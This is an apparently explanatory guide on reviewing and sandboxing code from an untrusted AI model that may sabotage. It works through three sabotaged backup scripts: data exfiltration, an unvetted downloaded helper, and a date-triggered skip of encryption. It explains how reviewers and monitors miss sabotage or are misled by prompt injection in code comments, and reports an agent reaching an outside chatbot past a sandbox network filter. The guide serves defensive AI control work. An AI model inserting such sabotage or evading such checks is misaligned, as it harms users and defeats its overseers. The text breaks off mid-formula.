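# Reading or running code written by an untrusted AI model: what each check catches, what it costs, and how to choose under a budget

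## What it means to read or run code from a model you do not trust

An untrusted model is an AI model that is useful but might deliberately write harmful code. Its developers may have no evidence of bad intent but be unable to rule it out. The worry is sabotage, meaning code that harms the user on purpose while appearing to do the assigned task. An organisation that still wants the model's work has to decide what to do with each script or command it proposes before that code touches real data. Researchers use the term control protocol for a fixed procedure of checks meant to keep an untrusted model's work safe even if the model intends harm.

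The checker in such a procedure may be a person, a program or another AI model. It can accept or reject the code without examining it. It can do a static review, which means judging the code from its text and structure without running it, using rules, program analysis, a language model or a person. It can run the code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where the checker can watch the effects and then discard them. A sandbox run is of little use without instrumentation, which records the files changed, processes started and network calls made. The record from one run is called a trace. The checker can also ask a person. Every option except accepting or rejecting the code unexamined uses some of the audit budget, which is the money, compute, delay and human time available for checking.

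Asking a person to approve each command works badly as a safety check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when a coding agent requests approval before every command, people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The size of the gap between testers and classifier deserves some caution because the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was measuring its own product.

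### Why a shell agent has to run on a copy first

Most code that a programmer requests from a model sits in a file until someone runs it. But a shell agent, an AI model that types commands into a computer's command line, runs each command immediately, reads the output and issues the next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. People post disasters more readily than near misses, so we can't use these reports to estimate how often agents fail, but they do show that we can't rely on undoing the damage afterwards.

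A command's effect can depend on the project it runs in, so reading the command is not enough to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to clear out old build files and recompile. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, with a different build file, the same command deletes the source code and its history.

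So anyone who tests a command by running it has to run it on a copy. Caper, a tool built by Wu and colleagues, does this for every command. It takes a snapshot of the container (the isolated environment the agent works in), runs the command there with the network off, and sends a short report of the effects to a separate language model. If that model allows the command, the effects stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. *NaSh* (2025) proposes a shell for model-written commands that leaves the judgement to the user, who can undo an operation or commit to it later.

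A copy helps only if someone judges what happened on it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) sorts commands into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and takes a snapshot before each uncertain one. Its algorithm restores the snapshot only when the command ends with an error code. This is sensible protection against accidents, but successful sabotage can finish without an error, leaving its effects in place. Rollback also restores only files, so it can't undo the theft of a password already sent to another machine. Wu and colleagues therefore block outbound traffic during the run and record attempted connections.

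### A backup script in three versions

Suppose a company asks an untrusted model for a script that backs up its customer database every night. An honest script exports the database to a file, encrypts the file and stores it on the company's backup server. Three sabotaged versions each differ from it in one way.

| Version | What is wrong with it | What a reader finds | What one sandbox run records |
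|---|---|---|---|
| A | Openly copies the data to an outside host | The copy step and the host's address | A read of the database, then an attempted connection to that address |
| B | Downloads a helper program at run time and executes it | The download and the execution, but not the helper's code | With the network off, a failed download; with it on, whatever the helper did that day |
| C | Skips encryption on the first of each month | A date test and a branch without encryption | On any other date, a normal encrypted backup |

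The code in Version A that copies data off-site is easy to find, but many legitimate backup scripts do the same. The checker needs to know which hosts the company uses before either the text or the trace can show that the copying is malicious.

Reading and running both leave part of Version B unchecked. A reader can tell that the script will execute code they haven't seen, which is reason enough for suspicion, though honest installation scripts do this too. A sandbox run with network access can show what that code does, but only for the helper that the server supplied during the check, and the file at that address can change before the first real backup.

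The harmful part of version C acts only when a trigger condition holds, which can be a particular input, date or state of the environment. One run on a randomly chosen date has a 12 in 365 chance, about 3%, of meeting that condition. Even on the right date, a backup file appears in the right place, and the trace shows the sabotage only if the instrumentation covers the file's contents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Caper, because its report describes a single execution and a tool whose effects depend on time, randomness or the environment may behave differently the next time.

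### One command, one script or one finished task

How much of this a checker can find depends on how much it receives at once. The smallest unit is a single command, which is what the guard in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks. The guard receives the command and enough information about the file system to identify the files it refers to, but not the user's request or the agent's earlier commands. *CARE* explicitly excludes chains in which an agent downloads a file, makes it executable and then runs it. Version B is such a chain when carried out as separate commands. If the backup script is already in a file, the command under review is only the line that starts it, which contains no trace of A, B or C.

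A whole script is a more natural unit to check for the backup job. The checker can compare the complete logic with the request, and in version C the date test and the encryption it switches off are in the same text. The text doesn't include the helper's code, the data, or the settings of the machine that will run the script every night.

Checking a task after it finishes gives the checker the most context, since they have the request, every command and the final state of the files. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for checking whole tasks, based on the company's internal use of a model that worked alone for long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records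 lasting file changes for a related reason. In one of its examples, the agent can call a tool that moves a limited set of files or one that deletes an entire shared cache, and both look plausible at the moment of the call. The drawback of checking at the end is that the effects are already real, unless the whole task ran on a copy.

More context does not by itself improve a model's judgement. Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A language model that read only the command let harm through in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins. With the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6% but false blocks rose to 61.8%, so the model blocked more of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. When it received the command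 and its observed effects, without the dialogue, harm dropped to 1.0% and false blocks to zero. However, the damage in these tasks happened on the first run, and none involved an attacker who delayed the harm, so the result applies more to version A than to version C.

People may also review more carefully when they judge a whole plan instead of individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the higher rate suggests that they are reading the plans.

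### Why a bug detector's score does not carry over

Many organisations already own tools that find bugs, but the published scores of those tools do not measure how well they catch sabotage. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a work on tampered compilers, explains that program analysis finds many unintentional vulnerabilities because they tend to come from common implementation mistakes. A saboteur does not need to make a common mistake, and can choose whichever form of harm the available tools are worst at detecting.

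Version A could be a tidy, robust script with no coding errors and still send the data to the wrong place. Liu and colleagues note that ShellCheck, a widely used tool for finding errors in shell scripts, flags quality problems but does not decide whether a command should be allowed to run.

Version C raises the opposite difficulty because it could pass for carelessness, perhaps a test setting someone forgot to remove. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the code-hosting company GitHub, uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as an ordinary, hard-to-spot bug, and notes that intent is hard to establish. In its random sample of 521 security advisories, 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, compared with only 0.2% of the vulnerability alerts GitHub sent to developers. A tool's score on a set of alerts like that would reflect almost entirely how well it detects mistakes.

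Looking for sabotage also changes how flags are scored. Flagging a real bug in a script that was not sabotaged counts as a success for a bug detector but as a false alarm in a search for sabotage, even if the bug report is useful.

Some tools are designed to detect planted code, mostly backdoors, which *ROSA* (2025) defines as hidden features in a program's code. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested one called Lily, which uses fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs). Lily found the backdoor in 90% of runs when vetting single changes to a program and in 83% when vetting whole releases. Its detection rate was 39% for the worst program in the release tests, and the paper attributes this to older, preliminary versions of the test code that feeds inputs to the program. These scores are much closer to what someone checking untrusted code needs, but they apply only to backdoors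 in particular programs, and a script that openly copies data elsewhere is not a backdoor in this sense.

### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Four quantities describe how a check performs against sabotage:

- **Recall** is the share of sabotaged submissions that the check flags.
- **False positive rate** is the share of honest submissions that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged submissions that are in fact sabotaged.
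- **Base rate** is the share of all submissions that are sabotaged.

Recall and the false positive rate come from testing the check on known examples. Precision also depends on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If 10 of 10,000 scripts are sabotaged, a check with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 8 of the sabotaged scripts, misses 2, and also flags about 500 of the other 9,990. Only 8 of the roughly 508 flagged scripts are sabotaged, a precision of 1.6%.

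Better recall barely helps here. A check that caught all ten would still have a precision of only 2%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1%, at the original recall, would raise precision to about 44%. Axelsson (1999) made a similar calculation for systems that search computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million log records a day, twenty of which came from intrusions. Even with perfect recall, the system could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them.

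The number of false flags also depends on whether the checker judges whole scripts or individual commands. If each of the 10,000 scripts had 20 commands, each sabotaged script had one harmful command, and the checker judged every command separately with the same error rates, it would raise 8 correct flags and roughly 10,000 false ones.

A base rate of 0.1% is plausible for code from strangers. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that screened 91,949 packages from PyPI, the public repository of Python software, over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, roughly 0.1% of those screened. The true rate would be higher if it missed any. Its developers had tuned it to a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it raised about two false alarms a day, so more than half of its flags were correct.

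The figure is much less certain for AI models. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. That is at most one alert in 10,000 sessions, but an alert is not a confirmed act of sabotage, and nobody can count what the monitor missed. A model that intended harm could also choose how often to attempt it.

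The 80% recall in the example is equally suspect because it averages over a mixture of types of sabotage. If all ten bad scripts were copies of version C, and the check were a single sandbox run on the fifteenth of the month without changing the clock, recall would be zero.

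## How to review the code without running it

A static review of the nightly backup script takes six steps. The checker pins the exact version under review, compares it with the task, and collects everything else the script will execute. They then search all of that code for known bad patterns and trace sensitive data through it. Last, a trusted language model or a person reads the code, using the earlier results to decide where to look.

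### Fix the version, then compare it with the task

The checker first computes a hash of the script, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. The machine that runs the backups rejects any file with a different hash. Version-control systems do something similar for whole projects. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a test of automated code review, stores the identifiers of the versions before and after each proposed change, so anyone repeating the test can recover the files as the original reviewers saw them.

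Every revision needs a new hash and a new review, because the fingerprint is useless if a reviewer asks for a small correction and nobody reviews the result. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had five language models write code for ten security-sensitive scenarios, then tried four ways of making the output safer. Some fixes removed one weakness and added another, often in new code meant to check user input. Those new weaknesses were accidental, but a revision also gives an untrusted model a second opportunity to insert sabotage.

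By comparing the script with the request, the checker can list what the request requires but the script doesn't do, and what the script does that the request doesn't explain. Version A of the backup script makes an unexplained copy to an outside host, and version B makes an unexplained download. Version C belongs on both lists because it encrypts only on some days and includes a date test that nobody asked for.

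This comparison works only if the request names every outside host that the backups may go to. Almost anything could fit a request to "set up backups like on the old server".

### Find everything else that will execute

A fifty-line script can start programs that contain millions of lines, so the third step lists those programs, the settings the script reads and any files it generates and later runs, with a hash for each. For the honest backup script, the list would include the database export tool, the encryption tool, the file that holds the backup server's address and the schedule entry that starts the script at night.

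The inventory for version B is incomplete because it lists the helper program's address but not its contents. The checker can reject the script for that alone, or ask for a version that checks the helper's hash before running it, so that the server can't substitute a different file later. Someone would still have to review the helper, which is much harder if it is compiled and comes without source code.

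Reviewers often need to look beyond the changed lines. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 review comments on 200 proposed changes to software projects. Experienced engineers verified each comment and labelled how much context it required. About half (754) needed only the changed lines, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed other parts of the project. These were ordinary review comments, whereas a saboteur could deliberately put the harmful code where a reviewer of the changed lines would not see it.

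An inventory can also leave out a file because it looks like data. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* that a malicious payload can sit in the file that describes a package on npm, the public repository of JavaScript software. The backup script has an equivalent risk if it loads its settings file as shell code, because any command in that file would run with the script's permissions.

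### Search for known patterns

A pattern rule describes a piece of text or syntax, and a tool lists the line number of every match along with the name of the rule. Simple rules compare text. Better ones first parse the code into a tree, so that spacing and variable names make no difference.

A rule for "download a file, then execute it" would find version B, and a rule for network addresses outside an approved list would find version A. Version C would probably get through, because date tests and plain file copies are common in harmless scripts. Version C is harmful because on one path it copies the file without encrypting it first, and a rule that checks each line separately can't detect that.

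Pattern rules are fast and give the same result every time, so they are a sensible filter before more expensive steps. But they can flag a lot of harmless code. Nguyen and colleagues cite a reported false positive rate of 75.5% for OSS Detect Backdoor, a pattern scanner from Microsoft. Rules also miss harmful behaviour in any form their writers didn't anticipate.

### Follow the data to its destinations

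Taint analysis addresses some of this by following data instead of matching lines. The analyst lists the sources, where sensitive or untrusted data enters the program, and the sinks, which are operations where such data could do harm. The tool then builds a graph of the program, with an arrow from each statement that sets a value to every statement that might use the value before something overwrites it. It searches the graph for a route from a source to a sink and reports the lines on that route.

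In version A, the route starts at the database export, passes through a temporary file and ends at the outside host, so the reviewer has a handful of lines to read instead of the whole script. The honest script also has a route from the database to another machine, so the reviewer still has to check where each route ends. In version B, the route starts at the network and ends at the command that executes the helper. For version C, the reviewer also has to tell the tool that encrypted data no longer counts as sensitive. The honest route then disappears, and only the unencrypted route taken on the first of the month remains.

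Nguyen and colleagues applied this to real packages, using a list of 256 sensitive JavaScript functions in seven groups. Reading environment variables, which often hold passwords, counts as a source, and starting another program counts as a sink. File and network functions can be either. Tracing data from sources to sinks reduced the average input from 162,920 tokens (the word fragments language models process) to 403. The shortened code kept 73.7% of the lines that used a sensitive function in malicious packages, but only 9.4% of such lines in harmless ones.

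The method found no route for 44% of the malicious packages and 67% of the harmless ones, mostly because the code assembled function names or commands while running, so the tool couldn't determine them in advance. Among the malicious packages with a route, a small language model that read the routes caught 72.9%, compared with 55.5% when it read the same packages in fixed-size pieces. Counting the packages without a route as misses lowers recall over all the malicious packages to about 41%. "No route found" can mean that no route exists or that the tool couldn't follow the data, so a checker who treats every such result as clean will approve code that nobody has analysed.

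Shell scripts are even harder to review without running them, and *ShellFuzzer* (2024) reports that researchers have done little rigorous analysis of them. It describes one analyser, ABash, that found bugs in real scripts but can't guarantee that it finds every problem or that every report is correct, because so much of a shell script's behaviour is determined only when it runs. *Caruca* (2025) describes another, Shseer, which works out what a script would do to the file system. Shseer needs a specification of every command the script uses, stating what must be true before the command runs and what will be true afterwards. Caruca generates these specifications by running the commands and recording their effects, so this kind of static review depends partly on earlier runs of the commands.

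### What no analyser can decide

Better tools will fix some of these failures, but not all. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, for any non-trivial question about program behaviour, no procedure can give the correct answer for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One example is whether a script ever sends customer data to an outside host. Rice's proof doesn't apply to whether a script contains the word "upload", because that question is about the text, and a simple search can answer it.

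No tool can always tell whether a script ever sends data to an outside host. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P that makes no network connections finishes. We would write a variation on the backup script that runs P and then uploads the database to an outside host. This script would send data if and only if P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

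An analyser therefore has to miss some harmful scripts, flag some harmless ones, or give no answer on some. For code from an untrusted model, giving no answer is often the most useful, because the checker can reject the script and request a simpler one. Rice's theorem covers all possible programs, and a normal backup script is much easier to analyse than the hard cases. A company could, for example, forbid scripts that build commands from text at run time without affecting most legitimate backup jobs. For jobs that do need such scripts, the company would have to grant exceptions or do without them.

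Running the code does not remove this limit. A sandbox run can show that a script sends data out if it does so during the run, but no finite number of runs can prove that an arbitrary script never will.

### Why reading reaches branches that test runs miss

One clear advantage of reading code over running it is that the trigger condition doesn't have to hold. For version C, an analyser can treat the date as an unknown. When it reaches the date test, it follows both branches to the end, one where the day is 1 and one where it isn't. The file on the backup server is encrypted in only one of them. The report can include the condition that leads to the bad outcome, so the checker knows which date to use if they want to confirm it in a sandbox.

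The advantage of reading code over running it grows with the number of conditions. A script with ten independent yes-or-no tests has 1,024 combinations of results, and a harmful branch that needs one specific combination would run in only that case. A reviewer reading the script can see all ten tests and the branch. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and fix bugs in operating system kernels, describes the same trade-off at a much larger scale. Static analysis of a kernel produces some false alarms and lacks some guarantees, but it can reason about paths that fuzzing rarely reaches.

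Reviewers can check only the code they can see, though. If version C took its date from a file on the backup server, a reviewer would see that the script has an unencrypted branch but not when that branch will run, which is still enough to question the script. Reviewers can also misunderstand a branch they have read. Many legitimate backup scripts do something special on the first of the month, such as keeping a long-term copy, and a tired reviewer could easily assume that version C is one of them.

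### Give the code to a trusted reviewer

The last step therefore needs the judgement of a person or a language model that the organisation trusts more than the one that wrote the code. The reviewer gets the script, the request, the inventory and the findings of the earlier steps, and returns a list of problems and a verdict.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a reviewer in daily use, one that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Most earlier attempts gave the model only the diff (the lines that a change adds or removes), sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is the fastest option, but the model often misses how the change interacts with the rest of the project.

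The team compared a reviewer that saw only the diff with one that could also open any file in the repository (the project's full set of files) and run code. Human evaluators judged the reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more of the critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. Because the comparison added both abilities at once, we can't tell how much of the gain would remain for a reviewer that could read the repository but not run code.

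#### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer can report everything it suspects or only what it is sure of. Trębacz and colleagues could move the model between these extremes by changing its instructions, gaining recall and losing precision or the reverse. They chose precision, on the grounds that developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They describe the goal as making comments that maximise

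P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C a cost. With some rearranging, a comment is worth making if its chance of being correct is greater than

(C(human verification) + C(false alarm)) / (C(saved) + C(false alarm)).

Suppose a comment takes an hour to verify and a false alarm does another hour's worth of damage. If the bug would take nine hours to fix later, the threshold for raising it is 2/10, or 20%. For sabotage that would do 999 hours of damage, the threshold is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs may not report a suspicion that would matter to someone looking for sabotage.

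However, the formula treats each comment separately, and in practice false alarms add up. At a threshold of 0.2%, a person could check hundreds of comments for each correct one, and Axelsson expected people to start ignoring alarms in that situation. A low threshold makes sense only if another check filters the flags before a person sees them. OpenAI similarly distinguishes the reviewer it ships to developers from the automated checks it uses while training models. The training checks can be oversensitive because their false alarms don't take up anyone's time. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one system for both jobs.

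#### What happens with less review and with model-written code

OpenAI also tested how the reviewer's recall changes with its budget, the number of tokens it may use for thinking. The team measured how many problems the newer reviewer found at each budget, out of those that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the coding model had used to write the change, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

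Recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on model-written code as the budget shrank. This is a problem for an organisation that wants to save money by reviewing a model's scripts quickly. An acknowledged limitation of the test is that it contains only problems somebody had already identified. It therefore can't reveal problems that every version of the reviewer missed, or be used to check whether a new finding from a larger budget is correct.

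In deployment, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to conclude that the reviewer still works on model-written code. The gap could mean that the reviewer is slightly less accurate on it, or that people care less about polishing code they didn't write.

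Whether people edit their code after a review comment is only a rough measure of whether the comment was correct, because they sometimes accept a pointless suggestion or ignore a good one. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of investigation that the reviewer had been right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired as evaluators found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written.

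OpenAI reported these results about its own product, and they mostly concern bugs. The company hopes the reviewer will also catch intentional harm, but it doesn't report what share of sabotage the reviewer catches. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, and Trębacz warns that the model could learn to write code that its own review doesn't catch. An organisation that doesn't trust the model that wrote a script should use a different model to review it. Trębacz also reports that people have begun to rely on a clean review as proof that code is safe to deploy.

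#### More context can make a reviewer worse

Independent tests have been less favourable to extra context. Kumar gave eight language models proposed code changes that human reviewers had already commented on. With the diff and a short summary, no model found more than 31% of the issues those reviewers had raised. All eight scored lower overall when Kumar added information about surrounding code and tests. On issues that required understanding the rest of the file, where extra context should have helped most, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Kumar had no human baseline, and a second human reviewer wouldn't have raised all the same issues either.

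These models received a fixed bundle of context and couldn't look anything up, which may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's results. But when Zhang and colleagues tested five models inside a coding agent that chose which files to read, every model found far fewer problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. GPT-5.2's precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%, and its recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%. The agents made fewer than one comment for every six changed files or fragments they reviewed.

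A developer might prefer the quiet agent, but a checker looking for sabotage probably would not. The reviewing model still needs repository access to find problems that aren't visible in the diff. One reasonable approach is for it to review the diff and report everything it suspects, then investigate each suspicion in the repository.

### The same verdict for broken and repaired code

All of this assumes that a model's verdict depends on what is wrong with the code, and several studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that. They pair a function that has a known security flaw with the same function after its developers fixed the flaw. A good reviewer would flag only the flawed version.

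In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran this test on 68 models. The table gives results for four of them on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Right on both | Flagged both | Cleared both | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
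| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

The seven models that the researchers accessed through commercial services gave both functions in a pair the same verdict in 68% to 87% of pairs. If a model's verdicts ignored the fix, we would expect it to be right on both functions no more often than it was wrong on both. The researchers couldn't rule out that pattern for 37 of the 68 models.

The usual score for such models, F1, hides the problem because it combines precision and recall but counts each function separately. On a set where half the functions have flaws, a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 got the same score while flagging both functions in most pairs. Across models and test sets, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair (0.86) but barely with how often it got both right (0.16).

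Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, found the same pattern in Python with five smaller models. The models gave the flawed and fixed versions of a function the same written verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. Wiryadi also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answer. The probe gave the flawed function the higher risk score in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contain some information about the flaw that doesn't reach the verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a stronger signal with their probes, but it fell to near chance when the fix had removed code, so those probes may have learned mainly to recognise the kind of code that fixes add.

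A verdict can also be correct when the explanation for it is wrong. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the flawed code but gave a sound reason for less than 10% of it. Fewer than 30% of responses from the ten models tested had correct reasoning for both the flawed and the repaired version of the code.

These tests are harder than many real reviews. The model usually sees one function without the rest of the program, which makes some flaws impossible to judge. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs. The flaws were also accidental. But the honest backup script and version C also differ by a single branch, and a reviewer that reacts to what they share, such as customer data and a network connection, will give both the same verdict.

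A bare "safe" or "unsafe" is therefore of little use. When the reviewer flags a script, the checker can require it to name the line, the condition that triggers it and the resulting harm, all of which someone can verify. When the reviewer clears a script, it should list every network destination and conditional branch and explain what each one does. A simple program can then compare that list with the findings from pattern rules and taint analysis, and send the script back if the reviewer left anything out.

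### Text in the code that addresses the reviewer

A language model that reviews code also has the weakness that the code's author can give it instructions. The model reads comments, variable names and text strings, and the author can put instructions to the reviewer in any of them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A language model receives its instructions and the submitted code as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. It does not separate the two, whereas a database can keep commands separate from data, so that nothing a user types into a form will run as a command. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

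The basic defence is to put the code in a clearly marked section of the prompt and tell the model to treat everything inside it as data, not instructions. David C expects this to make attacks harder but not to stop them, and he is sceptical of filters that look for known phrases because there are endless ways to reword them. A program can also strip the comments for a second review, since they don't affect what the script does. If the verdict changes, a person should find out why. A legitimate backup script doesn't need text addressed to its reviewer, so any such text is grounds for rejecting the script.

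Some attempts may still succeed, so David C recommends limiting what a misled model can do. A model that processes text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. The model reviewing the backup script should have no passwords, no access to the real database and no way to start the script. It should return its findings in a fixed format, and ordinary software should decide what happens next. A favourable verdict should not override a failed hash check or an unapproved network address. This advice partly conflicts with OpenAI's finding that reviewers do better when they can access the repository and run code. To get those benefits, an organisation can give the reviewer a read-only copy of the repository and let it run code only in a sandbox.

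## How to run the code in a sandbox and what to record

Running untrusted code carries a risk that reading it doesn't, because the code can act on anything the sandbox lets it reach. According to *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in one of its training sandboxes had contacted an outside chatbot through a route the network filter did not cover.

Most of the work comes before the script starts. The checker decides how to isolate the script, copies the files and data it needs, replaces passwords and outside services with stand-ins, and picks the inputs. Then they run the script, record its effects, compare them with the effects the task should have, and delete the copy.

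### Choose the isolation

A program accesses files, other programs and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Types of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

| Isolation | What handles the script's system calls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host machine's own kernel, with limits on what the script can see and use | A flaw in the kernel affects every container on the machine |
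| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Some software runs slowly or not at all |
| Micro virtual machine, such as Firecracker | A separate kernel in a virtual machine with very few simulated devices | Harder to give access to special hardware |
| Full virtual machine | A separate kernel in a virtual machine with a full set of simulated devices | Heavier, with more device code to trust |

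*SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, argues for micro virtual machines. The untrusted code interacts only with its own stripped-down kernel, so to reach the host it would have to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine. Amazon uses Firecracker this way in two services that run customers' code. *SideKernel* calls container isolation weaker but doesn't rank every alternative, because the ranking depends on the expected attacker and on how well each tool is built.

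*Steerability via constraints* (2026) used a full virtual machine by default. It used containers only when the user and the agent both needed the graphics processor, which was too awkward to share with a virtual machine. Each container had a read-only file system, no special privileges and a limit of 200 processes.

*Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and micro virtual machines are excessive for Python code that finishes in 50 milliseconds, and restricts such code with ordinary Linux kernel features instead. That seems reasonable for large numbers of low-risk snippets. The backup script runs once a night, needs no graphics processor and will eventually handle every customer record, so a micro virtual machine suits it better.

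### Copy what the script needs

Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an open-source sandbox for AI agents, gives each job two disk layers. The lower layer is a read-only copy of the project, and the upper layer starts empty and receives everything the job writes. The checker can then list the exact changes by reading the upper layer, without comparing the whole project before and after the job. The copy leaves out the project's version history and the kinds of file that usually hold credentials.

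For the backup script, the copy needs the export and encryption tools, the settings file and a database. The database should have the same structure as the real one but contain invented customers, so that no real customer's data can leak if the isolation fails. If the invented customers share a surname that appears nowhere else, the checker can search for it in every file the script writes and everything it sends.

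The invented data in the sandbox should match the real data in size and variety. Some code behaves differently when a table is large, a field is empty or a name contains an accent, and a test on ten tidy rows would miss that behavior.

### Replace passwords and outside services

An agent inside Tracekit Box never holds a real password, only a placeholder. A program on the host replaces the placeholder with the real password only in requests to the approved service. This arrangement is for agents doing real work. A test of the backup script can instead use a fake password and a stand-in backup server that accepts it and keeps whatever it receives.

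The checker must also decide how to handle the script's attempts to contact any other host. Blocking the connection is safest, but then the checker can't see what the script would have done next. With version A, the trace would include the attempt to reach an outside address but not what the script would have sent. If a stand-in server inside the sandbox accepts the connection instead, the checker receives the file and can search it for the invented surname.

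Version B needs more preparation because the stand-in doesn't have the helper program. Someone can download the helper separately, record its hash and put the saved copy on the stand-in. The run then shows what that copy does, which is useful only if the real script rejects any helper with a different hash.

For jobs that need a real outside service, Tracekit Box uses a list of approved hosts and holds a connection to any other host for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it. Ghosh acknowledges that an approved host could pass data on to someone else. On most encrypted connections, the tool can detect only which host the agent contacted, not what it sent. Tracekit Box is a first version. It has passed its developer's own 13 end-to-end checks, which is evidence that its parts work together but not that an attacker couldn't get past them.

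The trace should include the network setting because it can change what software does. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026, *MuninAI*) gave an AI research assistant the same questions with different levels of network access, and its accuracy changed by 17 to 21 percentage points. They studied literature search rather than sabotage, but a checker who tests a script offline and then runs it online also changes its network access.

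### Choose the inputs and the date

A run exercises only the branches whose conditions hold. Suppose a harmful branch acts on a share p of inputs, and the checker draws the input for each run at random, independently of the others. The chance that all n runs miss the branch is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one run reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A branch that acts on 1% of inputs has a 39% chance of showing up in 50 runs and a 95% chance in 300. More generally, a branch that acts on a fraction 3/n of inputs has roughly a 5% chance of not showing up in n runs. So 300 clean runs make it unlikely that a harmful branch acts on much more than 1% of inputs, but they are weak evidence against rarer ones. A branch that affects one customer in a million would need about three million runs for the same 95% chance of showing up. A branch triggered by one particular combination of ten yes-or-no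 conditions would need 3,067 runs, if all combinations are equally likely.

All of this depends on the runs being independent, and for dates they usually aren't. If the checker runs the script 300 times this afternoon, all 300 runs have the same date. Suppose a condition that all the runs share holds with probability q, and that when it holds, each run reaches the harmful branch with probability r. The chance of seeing the harm is then

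q × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

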